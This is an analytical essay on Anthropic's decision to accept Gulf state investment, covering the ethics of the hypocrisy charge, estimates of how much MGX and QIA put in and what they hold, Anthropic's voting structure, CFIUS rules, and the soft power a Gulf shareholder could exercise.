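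The principle works best when the harm comes from what everyone does together. The voter's $1,000 achieves nothing by itself because a hospital needs a minimum sum. If she wanted the tax to pay for meals for hungry children instead, her $1,000 would feed some of them even if no one else paid. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed the similar problem of whether wealthy people who believe in equality can justify keeping their money in an unequal society. He found many of their usual justifications weak.

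This argument fails completely when an act is wrong no matter who does it. A construction company might campaign against bribery because bribes corrupt officials. If the campaign fails and its competitors keep paying bribes, the company will lose contracts by staying honest. But its own bribes would also corrupt officials, and having tried to get bribery banned would not excuse them.

One developer's restraint may matter more for some of Amodei's concerns about the Gulf than for others. Whether authoritarian states gain military dominance through AI depends on how many chips the whole industry sends them, so one developer's restraint may change little. It matters more for the concern about enriching their rulers, because Anthropic's profits add to a Gulf fund's wealth whether or not OpenAI's do too, although a fund that Anthropic turns away can invest in another company. Amodei's principle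 is therefore a good answer to a critic who worries about the balance of power, but a much weaker one to a critic who thinks nobody should go into business with a dictatorship.

The principle also assumes that doing X leaves the chances of a ban unchanged, which is often false. If newspapers found that the voter kept her savings in a legal offshore account, her position on tax rates would still be consistent, but her campaign might lose support. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that Anthropic's conflicting roles, including AI developer and policy advocate, put all of them at risk. He wrote this after three other events had led to attacks on the company's credibility, but a Gulf stake could have the same effect. Opponents of export controls can ask why the Emirates should be trusted with Anthropic's shares but not with Nvidia's chips.

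Amodei treated accusations of hypocrisy as a problem for the communications staff. But if officials listen to Anthropic partly because they believe it means what it says, even an unfair accusation could make chip controls harder to win. Officials may also stop listening to a company that no longer builds frontier models. Amodei could reasonably have thought this was the greater danger, though the published excerpts don't show that he compared the two.

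### Which policy had failed?

Amodei's principle covers people who do the very thing they wanted to ban, which doesn't quite describe Anthropic. The policy that had failed concerned chips and data centres, but Anthropic now wanted to sell shares. It had never asked Washington to stop AI developers from taking Gulf money and had even welcomed foreign investment in American data centres.

This becomes clear when one tries to define X. If X is building huge data centres in the Gulf, Anthropic had wanted to restrict it but was not about to do it. If X is taking money from Gulf governments, Anthropic was about to do it but had not tried to get it banned. One could define X more broadly as becoming dependent on the Gulf, which Amodei hints at when he writes of getting "deeper and deeper in bed". But then investment creates a smaller amount of the same dependence as data centres, which makes it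 harder to maintain that a financial stake is safe.

Amodei made two separate defences. He argued that Anthropic had never opposed investment, only the transfer of the supply chain, and that the AI race had forced it to take the money. He needed the second defence only if there was something wrong with taking the money, and Anthropic's consistent record on chips cannot show that there wasn't.

The two defences are compatible. Anthropic may have thought that handing over the supply chain was unacceptable and that taking Gulf money was merely undesirable, because it would enrich dictators and give them some soft power. It could then have avoided the money while it could compete without it, and changed its mind when its rivals pulled ahead. This fits the memo's mixture of confidence and regret better than either defence alone.

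On this reading, however, the failure of Anthropic's policy explains the decision but doesn't justify it. Suppose a haulage company obeys the speed limit while its competitors ignore it. It can fairly complain of a disadvantage. But if it makes up the difference by working for a client it used to turn away on moral grounds, whether that is acceptable depends on the client and the work, not on its competitors' speeding. Likewise, the case for Gulf money has to rest on how much good the money does and how much harm the investors could do with their stake.

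Anthropic's policy had not failed altogether, either. President Trump had rescinded the Diffusion Rule and was letting Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, but the AI Action Plan his administration published three days after the memo endorsed chip export controls and suggested using location verification to enforce them, according to the newsletter Transformer. Transformer also reported that Anthropic spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, against OpenAI's $620,000. That money paid for lobbying on every subject, but it suggests that Anthropic was making a real effort to win rules rather than using their absence as a pretext.

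Anthropic made no such effort over investment. If Amodei believed that Gulf shareholders would gain soft power over AI developers, and that no company could afford to turn down their money alone, the obvious remedy was a rule for all developers. Anthropic could have asked for a cap on the stakes that foreign governments may hold in frontier developers, or for a duty to disclose them. Neither its submissions to Washington nor the published parts of the memo contain such a request, whereas the voter in the example had campaigned for the tax.

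### The reactions and the charge of hypocrisy

Most coverage of the leak focused on the gap between the memo and Anthropic's reputation. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the memo with Amodei's demand in *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Kurko made the same comparison and called the decision an "about-face", but also described AI companies' conundrum as "potentially unavoidable". He doubted that Amodei could keep to his limits without falling behind.

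Tangermann was much more hostile. He accused Amodei of putting money ahead of his conscience and wrote that AI companies were abandoning the ethical practices on which they had built their reputations. He dismissed the distinction between taking Gulf money and building in the Gulf as an attempt to "twist the narrative", without explaining what was wrong with it. He made a better point about Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave. It draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the governments Anthropic was approaching violate much of that declaration, a problem that keeping chips out of the Gulf does not address.

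Evans came closest to defending the decision. He called it a race for capital and wrote that if others were willing to take the money, Amodei could not risk falling behind. This explains why a chief executive would take it, but Evans did not argue that doing so was right. He also wrote that Amodei had previously ruled the money out on human rights grounds, whereas CNBC's sources in 2024 had cited national security as the reason for refusing the Saudis. The memo's answer works better for the national security concern, because withholding control from an investor can address that concern but not an objection to enriching a government that abuses human rights.

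Whether Anthropic was hypocritical or had changed its mind depends partly on what hypocrisy is. R. Jay Wallace gave an influential account in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010). He argues that people who blame others for something commit themselves to examining their own conduct by the same standard. Hypocrites blame others without doing this, and shield themselves from blame as though their own interests counted for more. Wallace thinks this offends against the equal standing of persons, and concludes that hypocrites lack the standing to criticise others for the same fault.

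On this account, campaigning for a rule is different from blaming people. A voter who pays only the taxes she owes can argue for higher taxes without hypocrisy, but not call her neighbours selfish for not voluntarily paying more. Before July 2025, Anthropic had mostly campaigned. It asked the government for rules and warned of the dangers of training models abroad, and it had not publicly attacked OpenAI or xAI for having Gulf shareholders. Now that it has taken Gulf money itself, it would be hypocritical to start. It can still criticise competitors for building training clusters in the Gulf, as long as it builds none there.

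Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller reach a similar result in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018). They describe a hypocrite as someone who is readier to blame others than themselves for the same fault, without a good reason for the difference. Anthropic can offer a reason, which is that investors can't use shares to train a model but could use a data centre to do so. The strength of that reason depends on whether money can be kept separate from the supply chain.

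The podcaster Rob Wiblin has defended a related kind of inconsistency. Writing about Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon, he said that the process he thought best as a general rule would produce a harmful outcome in that case. He argued that noticing this conflict and weighing the two sides "isn't hypocritical — it's clear thinking". Amodei could say the same about wanting a rule against Gulf deals while judging his own deal by its results. But he was less well placed to weigh the two sides, because his company would receive the billions.

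The memo contains some of the self-examination that Wallace asks for. Amodei told his staff that dictators would profit and that he disliked it, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide the problem. But he said this privately, and the spokesperson's public statement left it out. On Wallace's account, calling the critics stupid also counts against him, because it is a way to avoid applying the standard to oneself. Some of those critics were making the point about enriching dictators that he had just conceded.

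Nearly a year later, The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had published a policy paper in May 2026 on the dangers of authoritarian AI without mentioning that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. Matthew Tokson, a University of Utah law professor who broadly supports Anthropic's position on chip exports, told The Intercept that the stake suggested "a cynical policy position" rather than a sincere passion for democracy. Anthropic declined to comment.

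Anthropic can fairly be criticized for the silence in its 2026 paper, which condemned authoritarian governments in general but left out the one that was a shareholder. But Tokson's conclusion about sincerity goes further than the evidence, because people often believe in a principle and still give it up when it becomes expensive. The memo also counts somewhat against him, since Amodei gave his staff the same reason for opposing Gulf training clusters that Anthropic had given the government, and a cynic would have had less need to repeat the argument in private. This evidence is modest, because a message to an entire company is never very private, and Amodei was evidently thinking about how it would look outside. Even if Tokson is right about Anthropic's motives, they have no bearing on whether chip controls work, so he can doubt the company's sincerity and still agree with its policy.

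## How much Gulf money came in, and did Anthropic need it?

Amodei had told staff that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf capital. Over the next sixteen months, Gulf state funds joined three private funding rounds, and MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public. Neither the funds nor Anthropic published the amounts. The available evidence suggests that Gulf money was a small part of what Anthropic raised, and that other investors would probably have replaced it.

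Startups usually label their private funding rounds with letters. The valuations below are for the whole company at the price investors paid, including the new money.

| Round | Date | Sum raised | Valuation | Gulf state funds | What they paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA | Undisclosed |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX (co-lead), QIA | MGX: reportedly "hundreds of millions"; QIA: undisclosed |
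| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, QIA | Undisclosed |
| Initial public offering (IPO) | November 2026 | $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale | About $1.5 trillion | MGX | Undisclosed |

In its Series F announcement, Anthropic named three lead investors and 19 "significant investors", including QIA. QIA (2025) confirmed the investment on 2 September, six weeks after the memo, but didn't say how much it invested. If the 22 named investors had split the $13 billion equally, each would have paid about $590 million. Lead investors usually pay more, so QIA probably paid less than this, but this is a guess.

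MGX had a more prominent role in Series G. Anthropic (2026) named it as one of five co-leads, below the two main leads, the investment firm Coatue and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC. QIA was again on the longer list of investors. Two days before the announcement, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars". If MGX paid less than $1 billion, it supplied at most about 3% of the round.

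That figure is uncertain, because the sources said no final decision had been made. They also expected the round to raise just over $20 billion, but it closed at $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). MGX may also have paid more than the sources expected.

There is no figure for Gulf investment in Series H. *MGX boosts investment in Anthropic with Series H participation* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Anthropic named MGX as a significant investor, and The National quotes MGX's statement welcoming the round. QIA also announced that it had increased its investment, according to Entarabi's *Qatar Investment Authority increases its investment in Anthropic*. Four American firms led the round.

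Anthropic and its founders sold 1.127 billion shares in the IPO at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion and the founders about $2 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, and none of the seven is from the Gulf. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). In one week it had raised more than the $100 billion that Amodei had hoped the Gulf might hold.

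Much less is known about QIA than about MGX. QIA has not disclosed its stake, its total investment or its gain, and it is unclear whether it bought shares in the IPO. At the closing price on the first day of trading, each $100 million it put into Series F would have been worth somewhat less than $1 billion, but its total gain can't be estimated without knowing how much it invested.

### What MGX's gain implies about its stake

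An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that its stake showed an unrealised gain (a rise in the value of a holding not yet sold) of about $20 billion at the close on 19 November, when the shares stood at $97.17, Varghese reports. The shares fell to $88.91 the next day, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, so that figure was soon out of date.

MGX may not be able to sell much of its stake soon, either. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, citing the final prospectus, reports that nearly all existing shareholders face limits on selling for up to 180 days. The limits last up to a year for the founders and certain holders of more than 0.5% of the company. Shareholders under either limit can sell some shares earlier, in stages. MGX owns well over 0.5% on any plausible estimate, so the longer limit may apply to it.

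The size of MGX's stake can be estimated from its gain, which equals the number of shares multiplied by the difference between the current price and the average price MGX paid. The gain and the current price are known, and the valuations of the two rounds MGX joined give a rough range for what it paid, and therefore for the number of shares.

The calculation also needs the total number of Anthropic shares. Press reports such as Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) valued the company at $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price, which implies about 18 billion shares. Bercea calculates a more exact 18.14 billion from the final prospectus. This "fully diluted" count includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others but not yet issued. Only 13.22 billion shares were due to exist after the offering.

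Dividing the Series G valuation of $380 billion by 18.14 billion shares gives a price of $20.95 a share. At $97.17, each of those shares had gained $76.22, so a gain of $20 billion would require about 262 million of them. The same steps for Series H give a much larger stake:

| | If MGX paid the Series G valuation | If MGX paid the Series H valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $20.95 | $53.20 |
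| Gain per share at $97.17 | $76.22 | $43.97 |
| Shares needed for a $20 billion gain | 262 million | 455 million |
| Stake, fully diluted | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Stake in shares that exist | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Total cost | $5.5 billion | $24.2 billion |
| Value at $97.17 | $25.5 billion | $44.2 billion |

These estimates ignore dilution. Anthropic issued new shares in Series H and the IPO, so fewer than 18.14 billion existed when MGX bought, and each one cost more than the table assumes. Removing the shares sold in those two rounds raises the estimates to about 1.5% and 2.8%. Accounting for shares issued to employees would raise them a little further.

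Cheaper early shares have the opposite effect, because the less MGX paid per share, the fewer shares it needed to make $20 billion. Varghese writes that MGX already owned part of Anthropic before Series G, though it is unclear when it bought in or at what price. Even if MGX had paid nothing, it would have needed 206 million shares at $97.17 each to make $20 billion, or 1.1% of the company fully diluted.

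Shares bought in the IPO increase the stake but add little to the gain. A share bought at $83 had gained only $14.17 by the close, so a $1 billion purchase by MGX would have gained about $170 million.

The reported size of MGX's Series G investment helps narrow the range. Even a $1 billion investment at that round's valuation would have gained less than $4 billion. To make the remaining $16 billion or so from Series H shares, MGX would have had to put nearly $20 billion into that round, almost a third of the total, even though four other firms led it. More likely, MGX bought a good number of cheap shares before February 2026, or invested considerably more in Series G than Bloomberg's sources expected. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that investing over several rounds had kept its average entry valuation attractive. All of this points to the lower half of the range, so I would not read the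 $20 billion gain as evidence of a very large investment.

For comparison, the venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock at the offer price, according to Dina. Each stake was about 1.7% of the company, fully diluted.

### Mubadala's older shares

MGX's gain may be less than half of what the Abu Dhabi state has made. Mubadala's company ATIC paid $500 million for FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024, at a company valuation of $18.1 billion, according to Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024).

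Hussain Sajwani says the shares he bought from the same estate have risen sixtyfold in value, Gulf News reported. The same multiple would turn ATIC's $500 million into $30 billion. Sajwani's figure is round but plausible, because Anthropic's valuation had risen almost ninetyfold by 20 November and new shares had diluted the old ones.

It is not publicly known whether Mubadala kept these shares, sold them or moved them to MGX. MGX probably holds some of them at most, although the website UAE Perspectives describes MGX's investment as building on Mubadala's. If MGX had taken over all of ATIC's shares, they alone should have given it a gain of well over $20 billion. If Mubadala still has them all, Abu Dhabi's combined paper gain is closer to $50 billion.

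ATIC's $500 million went to FTX's creditors, so none of this is relevant to whether Anthropic needed capital. A Gulf state can profit much more from Anthropic than one would expect from the amount it put into the company.

### Could Anthropic have raised the money elsewhere?

The clearest evidence of other demand comes from the IPO. Varghese's newspaper, Gulf News, relayed a Bloomberg report that investors had ordered close to seven times the shares on offer. Order books exaggerate demand, since investors often ask for more shares than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order. The sale itself is better evidence. On 10 November, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to Bercea. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million at $83, and the banks that ran the sale took up their option on another 147 million.

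The 302 million shares added to the original plan raised $25 billion, slightly more than MGX's entire stake would have cost at the Series H valuation. Anthropic therefore almost certainly didn't need MGX to buy shares in the IPO, as other buyers were waiting for them.

Demand in November 2026 doesn't prove that demand was as high in the earlier private rounds, but those rounds did not depend on the Gulf either. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion, and Fortune (2026) estimated that Amazon's stake was worth at least $135 billion at the Series H valuation. Anthropic could also find a patient state fund outside the Gulf. GIC co-led Series G and is still among the largest investors, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

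Anthropic also hadn't spent most of what it raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Bercea dates the cash figure to 30 June, about a month after Anthropic announced Series H. Without that round's $65 billion, Anthropic would still have had at least $66 billion. Even if the Gulf funds had invested several times more than the reports suggest, Anthropic could have returned all of their money and kept most of its cash.

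One reason is that the business had nearly stopped losing money. Anthropic's operating loss fell from $8.06 billion in 2025 to $693 million in the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for that half-year at plus $3.9 billion. (The much larger net losses in its accounts came mostly from revaluing notes and similar instruments as the company's value rose.)

If Gulf money had an effect, it was probably to raise Anthropic's valuation. With fewer bidders, the company might have had to accept a lower one. Suppose turning away Gulf investors had cut the Series G valuation by 5%, to $361 billion. To raise the same $30 billion, Anthropic would have had to sell 8.3% of the company instead of 7.9%. Existing shareholders would have minded, but Anthropic would not have lost its place at the frontier.

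### What Amodei could have known in July 2025

Amodei had none of these figures when he wrote the memo. Anthropic's latest round, in March 2025, had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and even that looked expensive. The venture firm Notable Capital puzzled its own backers by investing, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic was still behind OpenAI, and DeepSeek had released its R1 model only weeks before. Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 was more than twice what that round had raised, so it needed new capital from someone.

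Anthropic's rivals had already raised money from the Gulf. QIA, Oman's state fund and the Saudi firm Kingdom Holding invested in xAI in December 2024, according to Fortune (2026). A chief executive who expected training costs to keep rising could reasonably worry that their company would be the only frontier developer without access to that money.

Other evidence available that summer suggested that Anthropic had less need of Gulf money. Its annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. Six weeks after the memo, it announced a $13 billion round led by three American firms, and it was presumably already talking to at least some of those investors when Amodei wrote. He could have closed that round without QIA and approached the Gulf only if a later one fell short.

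Waiting was also risky, because a company that needs money urgently gets worse terms, and a fund it has turned away may not come back. Seeking Gulf capital in July 2025 was therefore defensible as insurance. But the stronger claim that Anthropic would struggle substantially without it was doubtful even then and looks wrong in hindsight.

The insurance argument also gets weaker with each round, because the uncertainty of July 2025 can't justify later decisions to take Gulf money. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $14 billion by February 2026 and $47 billion by May. The company had far more evidence of demand than Amodei had when he wrote the memo, yet it admitted MGX as a co-lead and then accepted more money from both funds.

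### The $900 billion in computing commitments

Anthropic's defenders can argue that its cash is small compared with what it has promised to spend, so it cannot be selective about its investors. Mowshowitz put its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion in October 2026 and expected it to need more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing a few days later gave a figure of $895.4 billion. The final prospectus raised total committed spending to about $900.9 billion, including at least $110 billion for Amazon and $121 billion for Google. Anthropic had also returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, as Rijo's title indicates.

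But Anthropic doesn't have to pay the $900 billion at once. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and some of the contracts run into the 2030s. The cash Anthropic held in June and the proceeds of its listing add up to almost $250 billion, more than three times that year's bill. It will have to pay most of the rest from revenue, which was running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October, or from further fundraising. A Gulf contribution of $5 billion would be useful, but it would cover only about half of one percent of the $900 billion, so losing it would not decide whether Anthropic can pay.

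Anthropic also made these commitments partly because it had succeeded in raising money. Between January and June 2026, well after the memo, it signed agreements requiring minimum payments of about $417 billion. With less capital it could have committed to less, but it might then have fallen behind OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in a single round that MGX co-led.

A better version of the reply is that, without Gulf money, Anthropic might have depended more on the companies that sell it chips and computing capacity, which already provide much of its other funding. Zinner explains that $12.5 billion of the private sale to Google and AMD counted towards financing they had already agreed to provide, and that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw some of their money. Investors that sell Anthropic nothing might make it less dependent on its suppliers. The Gulf funds have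 that advantage, but so do GIC and the American investment firms.

The order of events gives little support to the idea that Gulf money was worth more to Anthropic than the sum itself because it attracted other investors. Large early commitments can have that effect, since other investors take them as a sign that someone has examined the company and trusts it. But QIA did not lead Series F, and Series G was already expected to exceed $20 billion while MGX was still negotiating. The argument fits ATIC's 2024 purchase better, since ATIC bought more than half of the first block of FTX's Anthropic shares when the company was worth $18.1 billion. Any endorsement this gave Anthropic, however, came more than a year before Amodei told his staff that the company needed the Gulf.

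## What power does a Gulf shareholder have over Anthropic?

Amodei's case for taking Gulf money depended on the investors gaining no leverage over the company. Investors can gain leverage through formal control (votes, board seats, vetoes and contractual rights) or through the soft power that Amodei acknowledged in the memo. Anthropic's share structure leaves outside shareholders of any nationality with very little formal control. Soft power is harder to rule out. The stock-market listing weakened some forms of it but strengthened at least one.

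### Who votes and who chooses the board

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before it priced its shares, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
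| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few narrow matters | No |

The general vote covers matters put to all shareholders, including the election of the other three directors. The single Class F share is enough to decide every such vote. The founders decide by majority how to cast it, so any four of them control the result, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

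The founders also have ordinary votes. Lichtenberg (*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026) reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together add very roughly 10% to their 50.1%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this wouldn't affect the Class F share.

But the founders can't choose most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four directors through its own share. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote for renewable one-year terms, according to Zinner, so shareholders have no say in who joins. The trust had four trustees and one vacancy at the time of the filing. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former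 Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. That would be a serious weakness if the trust were meant to restrain the founders, but it gives a Gulf fund no additional power.

Outside shareholders would have more power in two situations. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes, so Class A holders decide. If the founders' company has fewer than three founders for 90 days, the Class F share lapses, and Class A holders elect three directors without it. The trust would still elect the other four, because its share has no expiry date.

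### What a 2% stake is worth in votes

Suppose a fund owns 2% of Anthropic's existing shares, the lower end of the estimated range for MGX, and all of them are Class A. Its share of the general vote depends on how many of Anthropic's shares are non-voting, because only Class A shares split the 49.9%.

According to Zinner, the final prospectus puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, before a small dilution from the banks' extra shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gave slightly higher figures from a preliminary filing. All of these shares are non-voting Class N shares. If there were no others, Class A would make up 72% of the company, and the fund would cast 2/72 of 49.9%, or about 1.4% of the general vote.

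But there are others. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, reports that Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds 6.5% of the stock in Class N shares. (Lichtenberg's figure of about 5% for the same fund probably counts shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.) Google was also only one of seven technology companies in the private sale alongside the IPO, in which Anthropic sold nothing but Class N shares. The other six bought roughly another 1.5% of the company. Class A is therefore at most about 64% of the total:

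2% ÷ 64% × 49.9% ≈ 1.6%

At the upper end of the range, a 3.4% stake would carry about 2.7% of the vote. The fund couldn't change an outcome with either the lower or the upper stake, because the Class F share has a majority. If the founders were deadlocked, the lower stake would carry about 3.1% of the deciding vote and the upper stake about 5.3%. That could matter in a close contest, but the fund would usually need many allies.

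MGX couldn't easily go to court over the trust, either. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and stay above 10% throughout the lawsuit. The Class F share doesn't count towards the total. Even at the upper end of its estimated stake, MGX would need partners with almost as many votes as it has.

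### Which shares and rights the Gulf funds have

MGX owns at least some voting shares, because it bought stock in the IPO, where Anthropic sold only Class A. It is less certain whether its older shares carry votes. Anthropic describes the holders of Class N as "primarily strategic business partners", which doesn't fit an investment firm well, but "primarily" allows for exceptions. Press coverage of the filing doesn't identify QIA's share class. The shares that Mubadala's company bought from FTX reportedly had no votes at the time, and it is unclear what class they are now.

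Some of this may soon become public. Large investment managers must report their holdings of US-listed shares every quarter, and Mubadala already does so. The first reports to cover Anthropic are due in February 2027.

There is no public report that MGX or QIA has ever had a board seat, a veto, or a board observer (someone who attends meetings without voting). Under Anthropic's rules, a Gulf fund could not fill a board seat by itself. But the founders could elect an investor's nominee, and a contract could require the company to consult an investor.

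The contracts most likely to contain such rights are among the exhibits to Anthropic's filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement. In an investors' rights agreement, a startup typically promises large investors regular financial reports and the chance to buy into later rounds. Those promises usually end when the company lists its shares. If the Gulf funds had such rights, they have probably lost them, though an investor can negotiate a private side letter that the company doesn't have to publish.

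MGX sometimes takes an active role in the companies it invests in. In January 2026 it took 15% of the joint venture that now runs TikTok in the United States, and its executive David Scott joined the venture's seven-member board. MGX would find it harder to have the same role at all of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, because American antitrust law generally forbids one investor to have representatives on the boards of competing companies.

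Every shareholder also has some rights under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated. Shareholders can ask to inspect certain company records if they have a proper purpose, and a class of shareholders can vote separately on a charter amendment that would harm its rights. Shareholders who own at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. MGX, an Emirati state firm, easily meets that threshold and could in theory bring such a suit. It would probably lose, since the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve.

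### How American law separates passive stakes from control

The US government has its own test of whether a foreign stake is purely financial. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can impose conditions on a deal or ask the president to block or reverse it.

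Its rules define control as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the investor uses it. A minority shareholder can have control through board seats, special shares or contracts. An investor with 10% or less of the votes does not have control under the rules if it holds them solely as a passive investment, meaning it neither plans to influence the company nor acts as though it does.

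Congress extended the committee's powers in 2018 because investors can learn or influence a good deal without control. CFIUS can now review a stake of any size in a business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor also gets at least one of these:

1. access to important technical information that is not public;
2. a seat on the board, an observer, or the right to nominate either;
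3. a part in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares.

A company's financial results don't count as technical information, so a fund can receive them and remain passive. Anthropic probably falls within the rules, since many of its users give Claude details of their health and finances. But a Gulf fund with a small stake and none of the three rights would not be covered by them.

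Most filings are voluntary, but a filing is compulsory when a foreign investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses and a single foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor. Mubadala, owned by Abu Dhabi, and QIA, owned by Qatar, meet the ownership condition, but no Gulf fund has close to 25% of the votes at Anthropic.

An investor must also file if it gains control of a company, or any of the three rights above, and the company would need an export licence to share its technology with that investor. It must do so at least 30 days before the deal closes. Failing to do so can bring a penalty of up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

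This second trigger connects share ownership to the export controls that Anthropic had defended. If the government had kept the AI Diffusion Rule, with its licence requirement for model weights, a developer of the most powerful closed models would probably have had to file with CFIUS before giving a Gulf fund a board observer. Without the rule, filing for the same deal might be voluntary. The rule would therefore have limited Gulf investors as well as data centres, though only investors who wanted more than a passive stake.

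The law keeps CFIUS filings confidential, so the public doesn't know whether MGX or QIA ever filed over Anthropic. But when Cerebras, an American AI chipmaker, tried to list its shares in 2024, it became public that CFIUS was reviewing a planned investment in the company by Abu Dhabi's G42. The review delayed the listing. The two companies changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared it.

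G42 had also provided 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, and removing G42's votes did not reduce that dependence. CFIUS can distinguish passive investors from those with formal rights, but a company may defer to a passive investor too.

### Where soft power could come from

Amodei said he was worried about the next funding round. The hope of further investment gives a fund power only if the company expects to need more money and has few other sources. Anthropic will eventually need more money for its computing commitments, but the IPO lets it sell new shares to any buyer. The Gulf funds had already become less prominent before the IPO. MGX co-led the February 2026 round but was only one of 18 significant investors that GIC (2026) listed for the May round. A listed company with a large cash reserve has little reason to please one investor among so many.

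The IPO doesn't remove this form of soft power entirely. Data centre projects often rely on private loans and partnerships, and the Gulf funds could still be unusually generous there. If investors lost confidence in AI and the share price collapsed, a state fund that could wait for returns would also become more valuable to Anthropic. Amodei's concern could therefore return when Anthropic was least able to resist the funds' influence.

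Shareholders can also threaten to sell. Before the IPO this was a weak threat, because buyers were hard to find and Anthropic restricted transfers. The IPO strengthens it. MGX owns an estimated 262 million to 455 million shares, equal to 23% to 40% of the number sold in the IPO. If it sold them quickly after its lock-up ended, the share price would probably fall, at least for a while. That would affect Anthropic's staff, who receive part of their pay in shares.

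Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer modelled a shareholder's threat to sell in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (2009). In their model, a large shareholder knows something about the managers' conduct that other investors don't. When it sells, the share price drops because the others conclude that something is wrong. Managers who care about the price therefore have a reason to behave well before any sale happens.

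Under the model, a political threat would probably be less effective. If MGX sold because Anthropic had criticised the Emirates, investors would learn little about Anthropic's business, and many would see the lower price as a bargain. MGX would also lose money on every share it sold cheaply. Its stake is only about 3% to 5% of all Class A shares, and will look smaller as other shareholders become free to sell. A hostile bidder can't take control from the founders, however low the price goes. A sale by MGX could hurt Anthropic for a few weeks, but it probably couldn't change Anthropic's policy.

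Business with the investor's other companies is a more durable source of power, because it doesn't depend on how Anthropic raises capital. It gives the investor power only if its group is an important customer or supplier that Anthropic would find hard to replace. Varghese describes MGX as a backer of both rival AI developers and data centres that supply computing power. In October 2025 MGX joined a consortium that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for $40 billion. If Anthropic came to depend on sites like these, MGX could influence it as a landlord even after selling all its shares. The UAE's government and state companies could also become large customers for Claude.

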